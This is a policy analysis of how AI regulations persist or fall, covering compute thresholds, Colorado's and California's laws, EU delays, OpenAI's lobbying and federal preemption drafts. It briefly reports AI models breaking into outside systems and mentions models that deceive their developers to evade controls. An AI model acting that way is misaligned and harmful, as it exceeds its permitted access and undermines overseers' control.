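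New alternatives may do more than unexpected losses to reduce support for existing AI rules. When California adopted SB 53, no state required outside audits of frontier developers. Illinois has since adopted such a requirement, and Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories. Legislators who accepted a law based largely on companies' own reports may come to think it inadequate and want a stricter one. A rule can therefore lose its supporters without regulation becoming weaker.

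### How many people have to agree

A rule's legal form determines who can end it and what happens if nobody acts. The table omits the courts' power to strike down a rule and Congress's power to displace state law.

| Legal form | Who can end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | It stays |
| Federal agency rule | The agency, after giving reasons and taking public comments, or Congress and the president | It stays |
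| Federal statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | It stays |
| California statute | Both chambers and the governor, two-thirds of both chambers over a veto, or the voters | It stays |
| Law with a sunset clause | The same bodies as for any other law | It lapses on a set date |

Suppose three bodies must agree to change a law, and each agrees half the time, independently of the others. All three agree one time in eight, so a permanent law survives seven out of eight attempts at repeal. If the law has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it, the same three bodies must agree to keep it, so it survives only one time in eight. In practice the bodies are not independent, and they agree much more often when one party controls all three. This helps to explain why federal programmes are in danger when Congress changes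 hands.

Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause. Polls in 2004 found majority support for the ban, but Congress let it lapse. In 2002 Congress created a programme to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, due to end in 2005. Insurers and property owners wanted to keep it, and Congress extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. A law with a sunset clause needs defenders to survive, while a permanent law can last without them, so renewal is a much better test of the argument from stakes than a permanent law's age. The insurance programme's renewals support that argument, but the insurers who defended it gained protection against large losses. A costly safety rule for AI developers might not find such loyal supporters.

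A rule that is easy to revoke can still last. Freitas-Groff cites a study of executive orders which found that they were repealed at an even lower rate than the referendums he studied. President Johnson's order on affirmative action lasted 59 years, although any later president could have revoked it with a signature. Legal obstacles matter most when somebody in power wants to repeal a rule. An obscure order may be safer than a famous statute, but few AI rules are obscure now.

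### When the subject moves and the law does not

The obstacles that protect a law from repeal also make it hard to update. Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been roughly $75,000 by 2024, but it was still $10,000, and banks were filing about 20 million reports a year. The police may still find these reports useful, but banks now have to report many transactions that would have fallen below the threshold at 1970s prices.

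The laws of California, New York and Illinois have a similar weakness, because all three rely on a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Only a few models exceeded it in mid-2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Mondaq does not name the analysts behind these figures, so they are better evidence that the number will rise than of how far. Sacks's comparison with Anthropic's draft bill implies that leading models already use about 10^27 operations, ten times the states' threshold.

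If the projections are right, these laws will soon cover many models that are well behind the most advanced, as Ball warned fixed thresholds would. The added burden on companies would be smaller than it sounds, because two hundred models might belong to a few dozen companies, and those with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from the heaviest duties. But the state office that receives the incident reports could have far more to read, and the important ones would be harder to find.

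The threshold can also become too high, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2028, well below the threshold. A company could then build a model as capable as those that worried California's legislators in 2025 without being covered by the law.

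The 10^26 threshold is therefore becoming too low for a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, and too high for one meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability. Moving it would solve one problem but make the other worse. Testing models' abilities directly could help with both, but it requires reliable tests and someone to run them on models the law does not yet cover.

The EU's threshold is easier to change than California's. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify the general-purpose models with the strictest duties, and the European Commission can adjust this figure without a new Act unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the yearly review of the law's definitions leads only to a recommendation, and the legislature and governor must agree to any change. The European arrangement makes it easier to keep the rule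 up to date, but also easier to weaken it, since officials under pressure from companies could raise the threshold until it covered almost no models.

### Whether a rule ought to last

Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench a bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Which mistake is worse depends partly on whether legislators will later correct it.

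Suppose a proposed rule has a 60% chance of being a good one. A good rule benefits the public by 10 units a year, a bad one harms it by 5 units a year, and after three years everyone can tell which it is. The table shows the total value over ten years.

| What the legislature does | Good rule | Bad rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts it now and never returns to it | 100 | −50 | 40 |
| Adopts it now and repeals it after three years if it is bad | 100 | −15 | 54 |
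| Adopts it with a three-year sunset clause, but renews a good rule only half the time | 65 | −15 | 33 |
| Waits three years, then adopts it if it is good | 70 | 0 | 42 |
| Waits three years, but by then a good rule passes only half the time | 35 | 0 | 21 |

Adopting the rule now and correcting it later is best, but Freitas-Groff's results suggest that legislators often don't revisit old laws. If they also struggle to pass new ones, adopting a permanent rule now is better than waiting or using a sunset clause. This conclusion depends on how harmful a bad rule is. If the harm is 15 a year instead of 5, the permanent rule is worth nothing on average, while the sunset clause and waiting for a rule that may not pass are each worth 21.

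Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 can reduce the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. They expect California's early decisions, such as how detailed safety frameworks must be, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years, but they do not want SB 53 to be the state's final law on those risks. The plan depends on legislators using the evidence. If California collects incident reports for ten years and never changes the law in response, the reports will have done much less good than their supporters hoped.

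Policies persist so strongly that bad ones may become entrenched. Stanford IRiSS notes that Freitas-Groff's findings imply that many policies are out of line with social welfare. People in 2035 may have to live with rules that legislators wrote in 2025, knowing very little about the AI systems of 2035. But rules against rare disasters need some protection from changes in public mood. After ten years without a serious accident, a costly testing requirement may look unnecessary, even if it has prevented one.

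A legislature can make some parts of a law more durable than others. It could make the duty to report incidents permanent but let the computation threshold expire every three years, with an agency setting a new one if legislators did nothing. The reporting duty would then stay in force even if legislators ignored it, and the threshold would not become badly out of date. However, the agency would gain considerable power, and companies could lobby it as well as legislators.

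## Which AI rules have fallen and which have stood

By December 2026, governments had dropped, replaced or postponed four of the best-known AI rules of the previous three years and left four others in place. Two of the first group, Colorado's AI law and the EU's duties on high-risk systems, were changed before they took effect. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect and still apply. These cases are consistent with the idea that a rule is safe once companies have begun to obey it, as one would expect if companies' own investment protects a rule.

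### The federal reporting duty

President Biden's order of October 2023 used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their safety tests. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had started using these powers. The duty was therefore in force, but the Commerce Department was improvising because it had no permanent procedure for collecting the information. In September 2024 the department proposed one that would require quarterly reports. Officials said the proposal would help prevent "dangerous accidents", according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*.

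President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The proposed rule stayed on the federal agenda until the administration formally withdrew it in December 2025.

Several AI executives and investors gave money to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, during this period. The New Republic lists the donations in its summary of an investigation by the news site The Lever. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $5 million nine days before Trump revoked the order. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $500,000 each in February 2025 and $5 million more the next month. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave $5 million in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in September.

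The dates do not suggest that this money bought the revocation. About $36 million of the $41 million arrived after Trump had signed it, and the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order. The later donations might have helped end the proposed rule, but it had little chance under an administration that had rejected the policy behind it. The donors may have wanted something else, such as goodwill in later decisions about AI.

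The developers did not fight for the order, which matters more for the argument that rules create their own defenders. In an August 2024 letter to a California senator, OpenAI (2024) cited the order as a reason why the state did not need its own law. It said that it supported the order and that parts of it "reinforced our existing practices". But according to The New Republic, OpenAI and other companies balked at the proposed reporting rule. When Trump revoked the order five months after OpenAI's letter, no large developer seems to have campaigned to save it. The order had not required them to buy anything they could lose, and defending it would have meant opposing a new president over a campaign promise.

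### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have cost companies much more to obey. Businesses that used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and assess the AI's effects every year. Developers would have had to disclose how they tested for bias. Each violation could have cost up to $20,000, according to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026).

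Some of the officials responsible for the law never much liked it. Governor Jared Polis signed it but stated "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that five other leading Democrats pressed the legislature to delay it in 2025. One was the attorney general, Phil Weiser, the only official who can enforce it. The legislature couldn't agree on how to amend the law, so it postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

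This gave companies a reason not to prepare. Suppose preparing early costs a business 10 and preparing in a last-minute rush costs 12. If there is a 50% chance that legislators will first replace the law with one that costs only 4 to obey, waiting costs 8 on average, so the business waits. It would prepare early only if it thought the chance of a replacement was below 25%. If most businesses wait because they doubt the law will last, few of them have an investment to defend when the legislature returns to the subject, and a replacement becomes more likely.

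#### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. It argued that Colorado was violating the right to free speech by forcing it to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's views on fairness. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague and objected that it would govern work done entirely outside Colorado. Its remaining claim concerned an exemption for the use of AI to increase diversity, which it said denied people equal protection. The US Justice Department, which Trump had told to challenge state AI laws, joined the case two weeks later. Its complaint, quoted by Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*, said that the law "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate".

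On 27 April, at the request of both sides, a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law. According to Mondaq, Weiser agreed not to enforce it until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI agreed not to file that request in full until the state had finished writing its rules. The judge did not decide whether any part of the law was unconstitutional.

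The replacement law came from a proposal that a working group convened by Polis published on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. Legislators introduced the bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The suit may have made them hurry, and without it they might have settled for another delay, but the state's leaders had wanted a narrower law since the day Polis signed the first one.

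xAI did worse against a state that wanted to keep its law. Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, from 1 August 2026. xAI sued five days before that date, again on free-speech grounds. The court refused to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law's passage and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The two laws are too different for a clean comparison, but Minnesota's attorney general fought the request, while Colorado's had already asked for a delay of the law he was supposed to defend.

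#### What Colorado kept

Under SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a business must still tell people when an automated system is helping to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can correct their data and ask for a human review. The business no longer has to assess whether the system discriminates, and neither it nor the developer has a specific duty under this law to prevent discrimination. For the first three years, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

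Legislators therefore kept the protections that a rejected applicant would notice and cut most of the work that applicants would not see. The unseen work was also the expensive part, so legislators may have cut it because of its cost or because few would notice. The change matters because applicants can seldom detect discrimination from their own cases. Suppose a hiring system rejects 60% of qualified women and 40% of qualified men. A rejected woman can get an explanation of her own case, but she would need figures for thousands of applicants to discover the difference. The original law would have required companies to look for such differences.

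Even the narrower law has an uncertain future. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general held off enforcement while his office wrote the detailed rules, with a public hearing set for 26 October. Mondaq expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

### The European Union's two decisions

Some rules in the EU's AI Act have fallen and others have stood. Its duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved a delay that June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the national governments agreed on 29 June. The amendment entered into force less than a week before the original deadline. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such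 as medical devices, by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause that would also cover the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began that August. When the Commission proposed a delay in November, it did not include them. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that taking effect protects a rule, since the same companies had attacked both sets of duties at the same time, and the Commission proposed delaying only the set that had not started.

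However, the two sets of duties also differed in how much guidance was available and how many organisations they covered. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies worried about the August 2026 date for the high-risk duties because they lacked technical standards and guidelines on how to comply. Developers of general-purpose models had a code of practice to follow from July 2025, and most of the largest American ones signed all or part of it. The high-risk duties also apply to many employers, banks and public bodies, while the strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to a small number of developers.

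If investing in compliance leads companies to defend a rule, some should have opposed the delay. Firms that had already prepared their hiring software would lose their lead over unprepared rivals, and firms that assess such systems would lose more than a year of fees. But companies that objected are hard to find. Most of the opposition came from digital-rights groups, which had not invested in compliance. Perhaps few companies had finished preparing, because they could not fully meet standards that did not exist yet. The delay also did little harm to those that had prepared, since they could keep their new systems and save the yearly cost of running them as the law required.

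The Act's basic structure is still in place after the delay, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The amendment also bans apps that create fake nude images of real people, and it gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The EU therefore postponed the duties that covered the most businesses in the same summer that it started to enforce those on the largest developers.

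### Laws that gave way before they passed

SB 53 has lost nothing since Newsom signed it, but State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, weakened it a great deal beforehand. He cut the penalties and the protection for whistleblowers, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. He also narrowed several categories of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these changes among the concessions made "to address opposition concerns" and describes the result as "very light-touch".

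The narrower definition of an incident is one reason the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face ten months later. Wiener has since called leaving such attacks out a mistake, according to Pho. By then, the bill's opponents had already won much of what they could have gained by campaigning for repeal.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December in return for amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois, by contrast, then adopted the kind of audit that California had dropped.

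Colorado and California look less different when the bargaining over their AI laws is included. Both legislatures passed strict bills in 2024, Colorado in May and California in August. Polis signed Colorado's despite his doubts, and a much narrower law followed two years later. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and a much narrower law followed a year later. Only Colorado's first law counts as one that fell, because SB 1047 never became law. If Polis had vetoed the 2024 bill and signed SB 26-189 as a fresh bill in 2026, Colorado would now appear to have one durable AI law.

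### The eight rules compared

Nobody has published reliable totals for what companies spent complying with these rules, so the spending column is a rough judgement based on what each rule required.

| Rule | Legal form | Had its duties begun? | Likely company spending | Main defenders | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Executive order | Yes | Small | The administration that made it | Revoked |
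| Proposed federal reporting rule | Draft agency rule | No | Almost none | The same administration | Withdrawn |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | State statute | No | Uneven, with good reason to wait | Its sponsors and some consumer groups | Replaced by a narrower law |
| EU high-risk duties | EU regulation | No | Uneven, with standards missing | Digital-rights groups | Postponed |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Yes | Small | Safety groups, unions and Anthropic, later OpenAI | In force |
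| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | No | Small so far | Safety groups and some developers | Awaiting its start |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | No | Small so far | Safety groups and some developers | Awaiting its start |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | EU regulation | Yes | Moderate | The Commission and some developers | In force |

Two of the three rules whose duties had begun are still standing, compared with two of the five whose duties had not. This pattern is weak, since randomly reassigning the eight outcomes among the eight rules would leave at least two of those three standing half the time. The cases are also not independent. The proposed federal rule was meant to carry out Biden's order, and Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the table contains perhaps five separate cases.

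The table also does not show that spending protected any of the rules. Companies had probably spent little on complying with SB 53, because it mostly wrote into law what the large developers were already doing. Anthropic described the law this way in the letter of support that the committee quotes. It also argued that, without a law, competition might push laboratories to cut back their own safety programmes. A company could want a law that binds its rivals for that reason, even if it had spent little on complying.

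SB 53's defenders also supported it from the start. More than 50 organisations registered their support before the final vote, including unions, children's groups and the University of California, while nine opposed the bill or wanted changes. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on either list. To show that a rule creates supporters, we would need an example of somebody who opposed it, was subject to it and then defended it, and OpenAI comes closest to this.

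### How OpenAI changed its position

News reports disagree about OpenAI's past position on SB 53. Engadget says the company opposed the bill in 2024, but Wiener did not introduce it until 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company lobbied against it in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* instead describes a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's main letter of 2025 never named the bill.

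OpenAI clearly opposed the first bill, SB 1047. In a letter of 21 August 2024 headed "OPPOSE", it argued that national security belonged to the federal government and that companies might leave California. Its position on the second bill was more ambiguous. In a letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, so the proposal would have let it satisfy California's requirements without doing anything new.

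A month later, OpenAI was not on the committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53. This does not prove that the company was neutral, because a company can stay off such a list while trade associations oppose the bill. The final law gave OpenAI a little of what it had wanted by allowing a state office to accept federal rules at least as strict as California's. When Newsom signed it, OpenAI and Meta signalled what the United States Studies Centre called "soft support", while warning against a patchwork of state laws.

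On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a monitoring duty limited to behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. By 9 September, the company also said it supported the RAISE Act and SB 315, and it endorsed four more California bills.

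#### Why it changed

OpenAI changed its position in two steps, which may have different causes. Earlier in 2026, according to Diario TI, it began describing state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. It may have found SB 53 cheap to comply with, or it may have expected more state laws whatever it did and wanted them to match. It asked for a stricter law only after the attack on Hugging Face. By then it had been subject to SB 53 for more than six months without publicly asking for anything tougher.

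Money may have contributed to the second step. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring. It said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and would use a good deal of computing power. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requested rules could work as a "moat" by making smaller competitors pay for similar systems. In 2025, OpenAI had warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs.

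This motive resembles the argument that investment gives companies a stake in regulation, but in that argument a law prompts the investment. SB 53 did not require monitoring. OpenAI invested in it because of the attack, and then asked for a law that would make others do the same. OpenAI also gives a different reason for its change of mind: in September, Lehane wrote that it had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in what AI models could do. A company would be unlikely to admit to wanting protection from competitors, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that complying with SB 53 changed its mind.

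OpenAI's support could also be shallow. Asking for a stricter law places no new requirements on the company until the legislature passes one, and OpenAI had reasons to look responsible while the attorney general was investigating it. A better test would be how OpenAI responded to a proposal to weaken SB 53 that it expected to succeed.

### Other reasons why the survivors might have survived

Only two of the four surviving rules have taken effect, so taking effect cannot fully explain their survival. The four share several other features that could explain it, and each of these explanations leads to different predictions from the idea that a rule is safe once in force.

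#### The surviving rules are lighter

If low cost protects a rule, companies should tolerate cheap duties even before they take effect and oppose expensive ones even afterwards. Colorado's replacement law fits this, since legislators removed the costly duties and kept most of the cheap ones. The RAISE Act also fits, because it has survived without having taken effect. But Biden's reporting duty was among the lightest, and the new president revoked it on his first day. Companies may leave a cheap rule alone, but they have little reason to defend it from a politician who wants it gone.

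Illinois's SB 315 will be a harder test because its audits, which begin in 2028, will cost developers money every year. If rules last because they are light, the industry will probably try to remove or postpone the audits and leave the rest of the law alone.

#### Companies had accepted some of them in advance

When SB 53 passed, one frontier developer supported it and others tolerated it. If that explains why the law has survived, these companies should be about as friendly to it now as they were in 2025, and the trade associations should be about as hostile. This is mostly what has happened. Anthropic still supports SB 53, and the associations have gone on to oppose new bills. OpenAI is the exception, but there are other explanations for its change in position.

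When a bill is weakened to make it acceptable before it is signed, the law's later survival looks more impressive than it is. Suppose ten states consider a strict bill. In five, the governor insists on a compromise before signing, and all five laws last. In the other five, the governor signs the strict bill, and legislators later replace three of those laws with the same compromise. The first group has the better survival record, but the only strict laws left are the two in the second group.

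#### They are young

Nearly all rules survive their first year, so a new rule's survival is very weak evidence that it will last. In early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. It had a 99% chance of lasting that long if its chance of repeal was 1% a year, and a 91% chance if it was 10% a year. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely at the start of 2026 should now favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48.

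If SB 53 has survived because it is new, problems are probably still to come, as governors change, budgets tighten and companies with different interests emerge. Colorado's first AI law lasted two years on paper before the state replaced it. SB 53 has hardly faced an attack in Sacramento that would test its defenders.

#### Opinion changed in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had broken into outside systems. Legislators or officials had decided on every retreat in the table before OpenAI's disclosure, although the EU published its delay three days after it. Attention has since moved towards stricter rules. In September a bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the largest models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative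 Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). California added its two laws on AI auditors the same month.

Even President Trump, who rejects a slowdown, met the heads of the largest AI companies that month to sign safety principles. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the principles as voluntary. They did not restore the reporting duty that Trump had revoked, so the change in mood has not brought back every rule that was lost.

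If the incidents are protecting the frontier laws, that protection should weaken as people forget the incidents, as James Q. Wilson expected of rules passed after a scandal. It also shouldn't extend to laws about unrelated risks. A model breaking into a company's computers gives people no new reason to worry about bias in hiring, and Colorado has shown no sign of restoring the duties it removed in May. Another serious incident would help the frontier laws again but might not help Colorado's.

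#### They cover few companies

The Colorado law and the EU's high-risk duties would have applied to thousands of ordinary businesses, including many that only buy AI products. The four surviving rules apply mainly to AI developers and place their heaviest duties on a few very large ones. Zach Freitas-Groff's study of referendums also found that policies were less persistent when they directly affected more people. A rule that covers employers and banks in every district gives more legislators a reason to listen to complaints, even if each business has less at stake than OpenAI does.

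Biden's order covered few companies and still fell, but a president could end it alone. Across all eight cases, every rule that fell either covered a wide range of businesses or depended on the president alone, and every rule that survived is a statute, or part of one, aimed at a limited group of developers. With so few cases, though, it is easy to find two conditions that fit them all, so this pattern may be a coincidence.

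### The next starting dates

New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 are both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If taking effect protects a rule, both should become harder to weaken over the following year. If the number of businesses covered matters more, New York's law should remain stable while Colorado's legislators keep revisiting theirs. The xAI lawsuit could complicate this comparison, because a ruling for the company on free speech might defeat Colorado's law without any change in its political support. Such a ruling could also encourage a challenge to SB 53's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks.

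The EU's high-risk duties will be a better test of whether companies defend rules they have paid to comply with. Businesses now have until December 2027 to prepare, and many should have the missing standards well before then. If some of them oppose a second delay because they have paid to meet the new deadline, the duties will have the defenders that were hard to find in 2026. If they ask for more time again, their spending will have made little difference.

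## Replacing state rules with a national law

A company that has paid to comply with a state rule may still want the rule gone if a national law replaces it. A developer that has built a testing team and written a safety framework for California can use both to comply with a national law. Its spending gives it a reason to keep doing this work, but not to prefer a state requirement over a national one. Auditors are in a similar position, since Congress could replace Illinois's audit requirement with a national one that gives them more customers.

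A national law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further on the subjects it covers. Under a ceiling, companies face the same rule everywhere on those subjects. Either kind of law can be stricter or laxer than every existing state law.

### What a developer gains from a single law

Suppose three states have similar laws. The work all three require, such as testing models and writing a framework, costs a developer $20 million a year. Each state's own forms, definitions and deadlines add $2 million, and one state also requires a yearly audit that costs $5 million. The developer therefore pays $31 million a year. Six more states each have a 50% chance of passing a law that would add another $2 million, so the expected total is $37 million. A national law would have its own paperwork, costing $2 million.

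| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 20 + 6 + 5 + 6 | $37 million |
| National ceiling, no audits | 20 + 2 | $22 million |
| National ceiling, two audits a year | 20 + 2 + 10 | $32 million |
| National floor, two audits a year | 20 + 2 + 10 + 6 + 6 | $44 million |

The developer would most like a national law that requires no audits and stops states from adding their own rules (a ceiling). It would also accept a ceiling with twice as many audits as any state requires, because it would escape the states' paperwork and the risk of new state laws. It would oppose a law with the same audits if states could add to it (a floor).

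Under the ceiling without audits, the developer saves $10 million by following one set of rules and $5 million by dropping the audit, for a total of $15 million. It can sincerely want a single standard and still prefer a weak one. Its response to a strict ceiling would show whether it cares more about the standard being single or being weak.

A national law would probably reduce paperwork only slightly for frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bills then before California, New York and Michigan shared important features, including a duty to publish safety protocols. State legislators can create much of the uniformity themselves by copying one another, as New York did when it moved its law closer to California's. Fear of what the next state will require is a better reason for a frontier developer to want a national ceiling on state rules.

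Companies that sell many kinds of AI product have a stronger complaint. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while other provisions restrict the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't resolve such a conflict by following the strictest state, whereas a developer that meets the strictest frontier law usually meets the others, because those laws mostly differ in how much they require.

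CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate is very weak evidence of what companies spend on complying with different state laws.

### Attempts to stop the states

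In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have removed state rules without replacing them with a national one. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew it would fail. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to a defence bill.

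President Trump next tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block states", as quoted in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026). The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Under it, the administration could only challenge state laws in court, as in the suit against Colorado, or put pressure on states that wanted the money. By June 2026 the effort had stalled, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected to federal attempts at preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle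 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The White House had more success by lobbying a legislature directly. Utah's HB 286, the bill that Doug Fiefia had to drop, resembled California's SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. A House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died there. Fiefia, himself a Republican, went on to win his Senate primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That month he also joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, in a letter opposing a new attempt at preemption in Congress.

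#### From a moratorium to a floor

That attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for limiting the states. States could still regulate how people used AI, but for three years they could not regulate how developers built it. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This was close to the strict ceiling in the worked example.

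The draft was stronger than the state laws in some places and weaker in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an event could count as a critical safety incident under the draft without causing actual harm, and that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk included damage from more than one incident. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, which the state laws include, and it exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

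In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption of state laws.

The federal duties and the broadest limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If the limits had lapsed, California could presumably have enforced SB 53 again. But by then the office that reads the incident reports might have lost its staff, and companies might have dismantled the procedures they kept only for California. In Coate and Morris's model, one period without a policy can end it permanently.

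In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Its ceiling on state rules covered only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but these are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, Trahan announced a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

Preemption may have become harder to pass because states kept legislating. A member of Congress who votes for it now votes to cancel protections that governors and legislators of both parties have defended in their states. California, New York and Illinois alone have 95 of the 435 seats in the House. But state laws also give companies more reason to seek preemption, and Obernolte himself represents a Californian district. The attack on Hugging Face and the Democrats' victory in November also came between the June draft and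 Trahan's change, and either could explain that change without the state laws.

The retreat has not been uniform either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Some senators evidently still thought that getting stronger federal powers meant accepting a ceiling on state rules.

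### Federal vetting without fixed rules

In June 2026 developers saw how unpredictable regulation could be without a statute. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly ruled out using the framework to require licences or advance approval.

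The export controls the government used against Anthropic that month were a separate power from this voluntary framework. They kept the company's most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A company therefore could not know from the June order whether it would be able to sell its next model. The rules that were supposed to settle this came slowly. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House shared draft standards with the laboratories by late July but did not publish them that month.

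Companies that had favoured light regulation now had a reason to want President Biden's reporting duty back, because it had made them hand over test results without stopping them from releasing anything. But if that was all they wanted, they could have asked Congress for a reporting duty alone.

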